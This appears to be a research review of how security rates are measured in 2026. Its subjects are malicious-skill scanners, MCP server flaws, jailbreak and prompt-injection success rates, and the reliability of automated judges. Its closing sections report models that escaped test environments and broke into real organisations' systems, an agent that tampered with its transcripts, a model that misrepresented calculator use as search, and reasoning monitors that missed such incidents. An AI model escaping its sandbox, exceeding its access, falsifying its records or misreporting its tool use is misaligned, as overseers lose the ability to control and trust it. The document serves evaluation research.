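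VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills with results in Holzbauer and colleagues' data from March, but only 8.0% in Koc and colleagues' data from May. Different targets don't easily explain this drop. The number of flagged skills rose only from 4,421 to 5,225, while the number scanned rose more than fivefold. The newer skills may have been much cleaner, VirusTotal may have withdrawn many of its early flags, or the two groups may have recorded its results differently. Without scan histories for individual skills, readers can't tell whether ClawHub became safer.

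Xiong and Zhang compared scanners with human judgment as well as with each other. In June, 61,990 ClawHub listings had results from VirusTotal, a static analyser and a scanner based on a language model. The three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of these listings, or 38%. Most of the agreement was on the 37,842 that none of them flagged, and all three flagged only 446.

Two reviewers with experience in software security then labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should review, which is a much broader test than whether the skill is malicious.

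| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 81% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 85% |

VirusTotal's low sensitivity partly reflects a difference in targets, since the reviewers flagged many concerns unrelated to malware. That difference doesn't explain its false alarms as easily. If the reviewers were right, VirusTotal flagged about 15% of the skills that raised no definite concern of any kind. The scanners also had shared gaps. The reviewers flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed, after weighting for how Xiong and Zhang drew the sample.

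### A census of tool servers

Agents also use outside tools, such as databases and calendars, and many connect to them through programs called Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected every server in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the 14,353 whose source code was available. The scanner found at least one high-severity flaw in 11.14% of them.

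Kraishan then checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, 42 from each of seven classes of flaw. Of these, 165 were real, a pooled precision (positive predictive value) of 0.56. Precision was 0.93 for software components without a fixed version number, which are easy to recognise from the text, but 0.17 for command injection, a coding flaw that depends on how the program later uses data. After weighting each class by its precision, Kraishan estimated that about 7.6% of servers had a high-severity flaw.

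The correction changed the ranking as well as the total. Command injection fell from 1.06% of servers to 0.18% and dropped from fourth place to last. Two studies that examined the same servers with different scanners could therefore disagree on which problem to fix first.

The pooled precision of 0.56 shouldn't be used to correct the overall rate because it weights every class equally. More than half of the flagged cases are in one class, servers that anyone can reach without logging in. Weighting each class by its number of flagged servers raises the overall precision to about 0.68.

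Kraishan's correction also removes false alarms without adding back the flaws that the scanner missed. A check of 120 files with no findings turned up two real flaws, or 1.7%. The scanner found nothing in more than 240,000 files, so if the 120 were typical, around 4,000 of those files contain a flaw, nearly as many as the scanner's 4,719 findings. With only two cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,200 to 14,000. Even 1,200 would make 7.6% an underestimate if the flaws were spread across many servers.

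The population of servers is unstable too. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Of the servers confirmed in one round of the study, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. A repeat scan would cover a noticeably different set, so a change in the rate wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone had fixed vulnerabilities.

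### Correcting a rate for known errors

Epidemiologists have a formula for correcting both kinds of error at once. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

**true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Apparent prevalence is the share of items that the test flags, which includes both true cases and non-cases flagged by mistake. The formula uses this share to estimate true prevalence.

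Suppose 500 of 100,000 skills are malicious, a true prevalence of 0.5%. A scanner with 90% sensitivity catches 450 of them. If its specificity is also 90%, it wrongly flags 9,950 of the 99,500 harmless skills, for a total of 10,400, or 10.4%. If its specificity is 99%, it wrongly flags only 995, for a total of 1,445, or 1.4%. The skills are the same in both cases, and both scanners catch the same number of malicious ones, but one reports a rate seven times as high. With the right error rates, the formula recovers the truth from either result. For the first scanner:

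(0.104 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.004 ÷ 0.8 = 0.005, or 0.5%

The example shows how a marketplace could flag a tenth of its skills when hardly any are malicious, but a high rate need not be mostly false alarms. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, two researchers labelled 200 skills, and a third helped settle disagreements. The detector caught 52 of the 63 skills they judged vulnerable and cleared 129 of the other 137, giving a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. Applying the formula changes the published rate from 26.1% to 26.4%, because the missed cases and false alarms almost cancel out.

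This result limits the case for validating detectors first. Validation shows that 26.1% is a fairly good estimate of what the researchers set out to count, but it does not reconcile that figure with the 0.16% from the same marketplaces. Correcting a scanner's rate only estimates the rate that the people who labelled the test set would have found. If two groups of labellers define a dangerous skill differently, their corrected rates will still differ.

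### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the scanner has the same error rates on the test set as on the skills being counted. The three published tests of Cisco's skill scanner in the next table show how unsafe that assumption can be. They come from Yang and colleagues' study, *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026). Holzbauer and colleagues found that the scanner flagged 16.7% of ClawHub skills, and the last column corrects that figure using each test's error rates.

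| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | "Corrected" prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | 95.1% | 82.2% | −1% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 45% | −106% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | 2.5% | 98.9% | About 1,100% |

All three answers are impossible. The tests used different skills and settings, and Yang and colleagues excluded ambiguous skills, which probably made their test easier. Settings alone can greatly change a scanner's results. On one test set, Yang and colleagues ran a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent with two different language models inside it. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 with one model and 0.79 with the other. A scanner's error rates therefore can't be looked up by its name alone, and this also applies to the language models that judge attacks on other models.

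A negative result means that the scanner flagged fewer skills than its estimated false alarms alone would produce. VirusTotal flagged about 8% of ClawHub listings in Xiong and Zhang's data, but their human labels imply that it wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones. With the same labels and listings, the formula gives about −80% for VirusTotal and about 40% for the language-model scanner. The two results should agree, since both estimate the share of skills that need human review. The most likely reason they differ is that the labelled skills came from a pool of 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly to an older archive, and that pool wasn't typical of the registry. Xiong and Zhang apply the error rates only to that pool.

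Some calculations give wrong results that look plausible. In the invented example, the scanner flagged 10.4% of skills and its specificity was 90%. If a test had measured the specificity as 91%, the formula would have given a prevalence of 1.7%, more than three times the true value. At 89%, it would have given a negative prevalence. Estimating the specificity to within one percentage point would require testing the scanner on about 3,500 harmless skills. Yang and colleagues had 591, even after combining seven datasets.

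The formula also becomes unreliable when a scanner's sensitivity and specificity add up to nearly 100%. The scanner then flags harmful and harmless skills at almost the same rate, so its flags contain hardly any information, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. This produced the 1,100% in the table.

A test set can also make a scanner look more accurate than it is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that Snyk's critical-level detectors caught 90–100% of 76 confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh. But they found the 76 by reviewing skills that their own scanner had flagged, so the test excluded any malicious skills it had missed. The popular skills are also probably more polished than the average listing on ClawHub, where most of the flags occurred, so they may trigger fewer false alarms.

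For something as rare as a malicious skill, reviewing every flag by hand is usually better than applying the formula. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces that produced 620 flags, few enough to check. Reviewers confirmed 400, which gives a minimum prevalence of 0.27%. Estimating how far the true figure exceeds that minimum would also require checking a large random sample of the skills that were not flagged.

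Without such a review, even a low flag rate can mislead. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) flagged 1.75% of 138,133 skills and called this a lower bound on the share with risky content, because they had scanned only the instructions, not the scripts. But most of the top-scoring skills they examined were legitimate security tools, so 1.75% is not a lower bound on the share of skills that are malicious.

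### Twice as many recorded vulnerabilities

The number of vulnerabilities recorded in all kinds of software has more than doubled in 2026, probably mainly because of better detection. The standard public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each disclosed flaw its own number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

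Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to people using AI to search for flaws. More searching raises the share of flaws that people find, not the number that exist, and makes software safer once someone fixes what was found. But the catalogue alone can't show how much of the increase comes from searching, because programmers may also have written more flawed code. Separating the two would require a record of how much code people searched and how thoroughly.

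VulnCheck also finds that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. If the 1.4% applies to each year's entries, the number of exploited vulnerabilities has doubled along with the total, from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026 so far. If the extra searching had found only flaws that attackers did not exploit, the share would have fallen by about half.

The steady share also doesn't show that attacks have doubled, because a vulnerability counts once whether attackers use it against one company or a million. Attackers may already have been using some of the newly recorded flaws in secret, in which case those attacks are not new. The 2026 figure may also still rise, because attackers have had less time to exploit flaws that became public in October than those from January. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault,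 2026) reported a separate VulnCheck finding that is hard to interpret because of the same delay. The 1% is lower than the overall share, but flaws found by AI also tend to be newer, so attackers have had less time to exploit them.

The number of exploited vulnerabilities depends heavily on who counts them. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found 141 that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds, so Google's figures, like VulnCheck's, suggest an increase. But Google's 141 is only about a tenth of the number that VulnCheck's share implies, and the extra two and a half months in VulnCheck's count can't explain a gap that large.

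## The case for comparing evaluation results only when they measure the same thing

Correcting for scanner errors did not reconcile the 26.1% and 0.16% rates for agent skills, because the studies had counted different things. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the same problem undermines many comparisons of attack success rates. Researchers use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new attack is stronger than an old one. Most of their examples are jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

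### What an attack success rate estimates

Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, compared with 40% on the standard one, but the trial followed the first group for two years and the second for three. The two survival rates estimate different quantities, so they don't show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part.

Statisticians call the quantity that a study tries to estimate its estimand. For an attack success rate, the estimand might be the chance that an attack works on a harmful request of a certain kind. Chouldechova and colleagues say that two rates can support a comparison if they have conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare their estimands, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't fix a failure of either condition.

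Several choices determine the estimand, and published studies make them differently.

| Part of the test | Two versions that lead to different estimands |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | Clear violations of a company's policy, or borderline questions |
| Attempts per request | One, or several hundred |
| How attempts are combined | The share of all responses that succeed, or the share of requests with at least one success |
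| Model settings | One fixed configuration, or the best result from many |
| Rule for success | The model did not refuse, or it gave specific and convincing help |

The same responses can give a success rate of 10% or 100%, depending on how the attempts are combined. If a researcher makes ten attempts at each of ten requests, and one attempt at each request succeeds, then 10% of the responses succeeded but 100% of the requests did. Studies report both rates under the same name. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate as a share of requests, while *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) defines it as the share of conversations that were jailbroken.

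### 392 attempts against one

The clearest mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues found is in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared their own method with an established attack called GCG. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, they reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG.

Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses per request for their own method, eight under each of 49 model settings, but only one per request for GCG. A scoring model selected the most promising of the 392, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted that response. A request with only a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but success rates of 89% and 31% are not evidence of that when one method had 392 attempts and the other had one.

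The general formula for independent attempts is:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Here p is the chance of success on each attempt and n is the number of attempts. If p is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and 99% in 100.

A 5% success rate on one attempt per request could mean that every request has a 5% chance of success, or that 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. In the second case, more attempts make no difference. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish between the two.

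| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every request has an independent 5% chance | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 5% of requests always succeed, the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results in the last row, which come from a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate is close to that prediction at ten attempts but far below it at 100, which suggests that some test cases were much harder to break than others.

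CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows a similar pattern. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, gave an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet five kinds of malicious task. The average attack success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt in every case had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded. Converting a one-attempt rate into a 25-attempt rate therefore requires data on how the chances vary between cases.

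### More attempts or a better attack

Chouldechova and colleagues ran experiments to see how much of the advantage reported by Huang and colleagues came from repetition. They used the same 100 requests and collected 49 responses to each under each of the 49 settings. With one attempt, the success rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings. With 49 attempts, the rate rose with temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are.

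A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance to others that had almost none before. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but when requests were repeated, many of those with a small chance eventually succeeded. Huang and colleagues concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable, but for a user who asks once, that seems to be true only of the highest temperatures.

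Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether elaborate attacks do better than repeating the same request. In a large comparison, Chu and colleagues had given each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request, but had tried the unaltered requests only once. When Chouldechova's team sent the unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%.

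The 83% and 88% figures come from different judges, and the 83% also depended on a temperature of 2.0, far higher than most people use. But Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to the same Llama 2 model. With one response per request, none succeeded under any of three judges. With 100 responses per request, half succeeded under the judge that assessed whether answers were specific and convincing. One researcher who read the responses informally put the figure at 42%. If a study gives an attack 100 attempts and the unaltered requests only one, repetition alone could therefore explain some of the successes attributed to the attack.

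### Eleven attacks with equal budgets

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 11 published attacks with the same limit on how many responses each could request from the target model. It used 200 harmful requests, five target models and one judge, and recorded the success rate after every response up to 100.

The ranking of two attacks on Llama 3.1 8B depended on how many responses each was allowed. After five responses, TAP led with a success rate of 60.5%, against 43.5% for Best-of-N, which relies on making many attempts. After 100 responses, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Both rankings are correct for their budgets. The five-response ranking matters more to a developer whose service blocks accounts after a few suspicious requests, while the 100-response ranking matters more to someone releasing a model that anyone can download.

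The study also found that an attack called ReNeLLM had the highest success rate after 100 responses on all five models. ReNeLLM also makes many calls to a second model, so attacks with equal access to the target can still use different amounts of computation. He and colleagues counted those calls separately, since an attacker may have plenty of computing power but only limited access to the target.

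Even within this paper, some figures aren't comparable. Best-of-N scored 92% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in the main experiment and 33% on the same model in a later one. The later experiment used different requests, a different judge and a limit of 20 responses instead of 100, so the gap doesn't show that the model became safer.

### Whether the requests are harmful

A test can also include requests that don't belong in it. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, ten for each of 16 categories, and reported that jailbreaks were most successful in the "political activities" category, with rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several were only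 questions about whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, so a model could answer "yes" without doing it.

A high success rate on questions about politics shows that models answer them, which is not much of a safety problem. Comparing success rates across categories would be risky even if every request were harmful, because nobody has calibrated the categories' difficulty, and the requests in one may be much harder than those in another.

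Differences in test settings cause similar problems for agents. In Anthropic's own prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the second figure fell to 57.1%. Quoting only one of these rates could make Opus 4.6 look perfectly secure or badly insecure.

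### A judge that makes more mistakes on one system

Two tests can match in every other respect and still give a misleading comparison if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. The expected result is:

**measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of attacks correctly on each. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second.

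A small change to the example reverses a ranking. Suppose system A's true rate is 55% and system B's is still 50%. The original example implies the sensitivities and specificities below.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True success rate | 55% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's specificity | 84% | 70% |
| Measured success rate | 49% | 60% |

System A is more vulnerable than system B, but its measured rate is 11 points lower. It would look worse than system B only if its true rate exceeded 73%. Rogan and Gladen's formula could correct both systems' rates, but only if researchers had measured the judge's errors separately on each system, which they rarely do.

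Judges make different mistakes on different models. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose work Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, noticed that their judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same paper, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% and 36%. At least one judge must have ranked the two models wrongly, unless the judges used different criteria for success.

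### Do judges disagree about the rule or the response?

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models and scored the responses with three judges. Attacks using less common languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a keyword judge, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Their success rate was 2.7% under the judge that checked for specific and convincing answers. These attacks ranked first of the eight under the keyword judge and last under the second judge.

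On one model, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English. The keyword judge counted these as successful attacks because they contained no refusal. It applied its rule correctly, but the rule was a poor definition of a successful attack, so a more accurate keyword judge would have had the same problem.

Judges can also apply the same rule differently. *MUSE* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 classified the same 190 responses under identical instructions. GPT-4o classified 23 of them (12.1%) as full compliance, while GPT-5.2 classified only 9 (4.7%) that way. A researcher who switched to the newer judge between two tests could report a fall of about 60% in successful attacks even if the tested model hadn't changed.

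In a much larger comparison, *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler et al., 2026) applied seven judges to about 563,000 responses. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges, was only 0.23. For one pair it was 0.033, barely better than chance. The disagreement was systematic, because some judges look for compliance with the request and others for listed kinds of harmful content. The researchers raised kappa to 0.805 by discarding the 45% of responses on which the judges were most divided. That gave them cleaner data for training a classifier, but it doesn't show that the judges became more reliable, because the researchers kept the responses with the most agreement.

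Comparisons with human labels give very different impressions of how good the judges are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of labelled responses. The best, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited four judges against 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average.

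Most of this gap probably comes from the choice of responses. *Coin Flip* labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the obvious refusals. Mu's first set included refusals, which are easy to classify. The HarmBench classifier, a judge tested in both studies, was right on 88.3% of Mu's first set, but on only 45% and 58% of two models' responses to unaltered harmful requests in *Coin Flip*. No single figure describes the judge's accuracy, for the same reason that no single error rate describes Cisco's skill scanner.

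Mu's second set also left out refusals, and 73 of its 330 responses were successes. The published scores imply that JADES flagged 77 responses as successes, 10 of them wrongly, and missed 6 real successes, while the JailbreakBench judge flagged 85, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18. Despite these different errors, the two judges' overall success rates were close, at 23% and 26%.

False alarms also accumulate with repeated attempts, because one mistaken flag among hundreds of responses is enough to count the request as a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested. After the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's positive predictive value, it had the lowest. This is good evidence that false alarms inflated its lead, but weaker evidence that it was the least effective attack. The correction doesn't add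 back successes the judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses it hadn't flagged.

### From a stress test to ordinary use

A stress test estimates how often a model fails on prompts chosen to make it fail. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how common such prompts are and on how often the model fails elsewhere:

**rate in use = share of hard cases × failure rate on them + share of other cases × failure rate on them**

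Suppose one conversation in 10,000 resembles the test, and the model fails in 5% of those, or five per million conversations overall. If it also fails in one of every 100,000 other conversations, that adds about ten failures per million, for a total of about 15. Now suppose an update halves the failure rate on the test but doubles it elsewhere. The test result improves from 5% to 2.5%, while failures in use rise from about 15 to about 22.5 per million.

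Sampling from real use would measure the total directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this before release. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write another. An automated grader then checks for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. After release, OpenAI can run the same grader on the new model's real conversations to check its forecasts.

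This method also reduces a problem with most tests, which is that models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of the traditional tests that OpenAI tried.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares forecasts from simulated deployment with those from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts did so in seven of 13, about what chance would give. These prompts also came from real conversations, but OpenAI had selected them because earlier models had behaved badly in them.

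The simulation did less well at predicting exact rates. OpenAI reports that its median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but for GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model's rates worked about as well overall. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed substantially, although a developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They think most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which can include how the model's responses are generated and how its tools behave.

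The same automated grader produced both the forecasts and the rates used to check them. If it misses half of all lies about tools, the two figures can match exactly and both be half the true rate. Sampling real conversations solves the problem of unrepresentative prompts, but researchers still have to validate the grader.

Testing a model on past traffic can't replace stress tests for rare failures. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Past traffic also doesn't show what a determined attacker would do with a new model.

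Outside researchers usually have no access to company traffic, but public conversations are a partial substitute. OpenAI repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. In the accompanying post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) present public chat data as a complement to traditional tests.

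### Are rough comparisons good enough?

People who defend AI systems have to choose models and decide what to fix before anyone has met both of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions. They could reasonably object that an imperfect comparison is better than none, and some results do hold under large changes in method. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the three judges disagreed sharply about the attacks, but all found Vicuna the most vulnerable of the three models. CAISI's new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack on the same model. Measurement error probably doesn't explain most of that gap, because it is easier to judge whether an agent carried out a planted task than whether a text is harmful.

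Many published gaps are much smaller, though, and a defender can't tell from the rates alone which ones would remain if the studies measured the same thing. Even a correct ranking can lead to the wrong repair. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a developer who relies on the headline rate may defend against the reported version of an attack and miss requests on which other versions succeed. If two versions each succeed on 30 of 100 requests, the headline rate is 30% whether they succeed on the same 30 requests or on two separate sets of 30.

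Buyers often don't have the data for even a rough comparison. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection for their models in spring 2026. Anthropic gave results for four kinds of use and, for three of them, showed how the results varied with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use, based on known attacks, and Google gave no scores. Any difference between OpenAI's score and one of Anthropic's would mostly reflect differences between the tests.

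An unequal comparison can still be sound if the mismatch works against the conclusion. In the experiments by He and colleagues, an attack called CodeAttack succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B with one response per request, while Best-of-N was still below 62% after ten. The requests, model and judge were the same, and extra attempts can only have helped Best-of-N, so CodeAttack was the stronger attack when few attempts were allowed, unless the judge's errors favoured it. The comparison by Huang and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because the method that came out ahead was the one given 392 attempts.

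Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt red teaming that aims only to find examples of bad behaviour. One confirmed success proves that a failure is possible, and a developer can start fixing it without knowing how often it happens. Deciding which of two failures to fix first is harder, since one may have a higher success rate only because it had more attempts.

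## Where the views part: the 2026 counts of unintended actions by AI models

Researchers on all four sides would probably agree that a rate needs a clear definition, a sensible denominator and a working detector. They disagree about whether definitions or detection explain more of the spread between published figures, and whether anyone can correct those figures without collecting the data again.

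If definitions matter more than detection, applying a new rule to events already on record should change the total a great deal, and searching harder under the old rule should change it little. If detection matters more, the reverse should hold. Between July and October 2026, companies and outside investigators published counts of unintended actions by AI models. These counts allow a rough test because Anthropic searched its records more than once for the same kind of event, and several organisations counted overlapping events under different rules.

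### Three incidents, then four

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts events in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. The search covered 141,006 test runs in which internet access was possible. The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one test attacked the same company.

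In September, Anthropic reported a much wider search and a fourth incident, which brought the number of runs to seven. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, including those from training environments, many tests unrelated to hacking, and subagents, which handle parts of a larger task. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a second review.

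| Cases | Pool | Cases per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 test runs | 21 |
| 6 runs | 141,006 test runs | 43 |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million transcripts sent to second review | 0.43 |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 0.0083 |

In the six weeks to September, the number of Claude incidents rose by a third while the number of transcripts grew about 3,400-fold, so dividing incidents by transcripts makes Claude look about 2,560 times safer. The kind of event stayed the same, so a better definition of an incident would not have narrowed the gap between the two rates. Some of the growth in transcripts may not reflect more runs, since one run that uses subagents can leave several transcripts.

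Anthropic found the fourth incident before it ran the wider search. The AI agent that assembled the transcripts for its July search had missed a batch that also had internet access. Staff came across that batch in August while gathering material for METR, and the fourth incident was in it. They then searched the 481 million transcripts, which turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. SecurityWeek described the discovery in that order, but The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, gives the impression that the wider search found them.

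Neither pool measures exposure well. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they offered little or no opportunity for this kind of incident. The 141,006 runs are a better denominator, but they probably still overstate exposure. All four incidents happened in misconfigured tests that one outside partner, Irregular, built. The rate among runs like those could be far above 21 per million.

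The July figure is easy to correct without another search, though, by adding the fourth incident to the numerator and the missed batch to the denominator. The rate becomes 28 incidents per million runs if the batch was tiny, or 14 if it was as large as the original pool. Both are close to 21.

### What the searches could have missed

The number of known incidents rose from zero to three entirely because of detection. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July dated from April, and the fourth incident dated from January. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. A chart by date of disclosure would therefore show a sudden rise in the summer, although the first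 incident happened half a year earlier.

Security specialists were more puzzled by the labs' surprise than by the events. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), several say that agents leaving their test environments is nothing new, and wonder why the labs lacked the controls to see it in real time. These specialists work on defences against such agents, so they have a reason to stress the lack of controls, but Anthropic's own dates support their criticism.

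More searching after July added very little, which could mean that few severe cases were left to find or that the scan was poor at finding them. In the only published test of its sensitivity, the wide scan flagged all four incidents Anthropic already knew about. A scan that caught only 47% of such cases would still flag all four about one time in twenty. That sensitivity would imply eight or nine incidents instead of four, a small correction compared with the 3,400-fold change in the denominator.

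Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would not establish how many incidents the scan missed either. If reviewers read 10,000 of them and found no incidents, up to about 140,000 could remain among the other 472 million. For events this rare, it would be more useful to add a few hundred transcripts altered to include known incidents and count how many the scan flags.

There is some reason to expect that reviews miss incidents. Anthropic tested newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, on the three July incidents. They caught two but missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5, an advanced model, had published malicious software on a real public site. The monitor relied on the model's reasoning and wrongly judged the environment to be simulated. The wide scan did catch that incident, but a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning will tend to miss incidents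 where that reasoning is most convincing. Some of Anthropic's human reviewers also made errors, dismissing correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

Transcripts can also be false, and if an agent rewrites its record, even a perfect reader can miss what it did. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR found tampering in 7% of the transcripts it examined for its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. That share comes from one extraordinary episode, so it can't be applied to 481 million routine records. Anthropic saw no attempt at concealment in its four incidents.

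### From four incidents to tens of thousands

On 26 September, the news site Axios published a far larger number. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators "would consider problematic". These included both failed and successful attempts, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

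If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, that count is at least 5,000 times Anthropic's four. The looser definition must explain much of the gap, because it includes failed attempts, which can never be cases of unauthorised access. The larger count also has a wider scope, covering at least two companies and including real-world events.

Trivial cases probably don't explain the whole gap, however. Mills also reported that the incidents were comparable to those OpenAI had disclosed in the preceding days, in which agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website.

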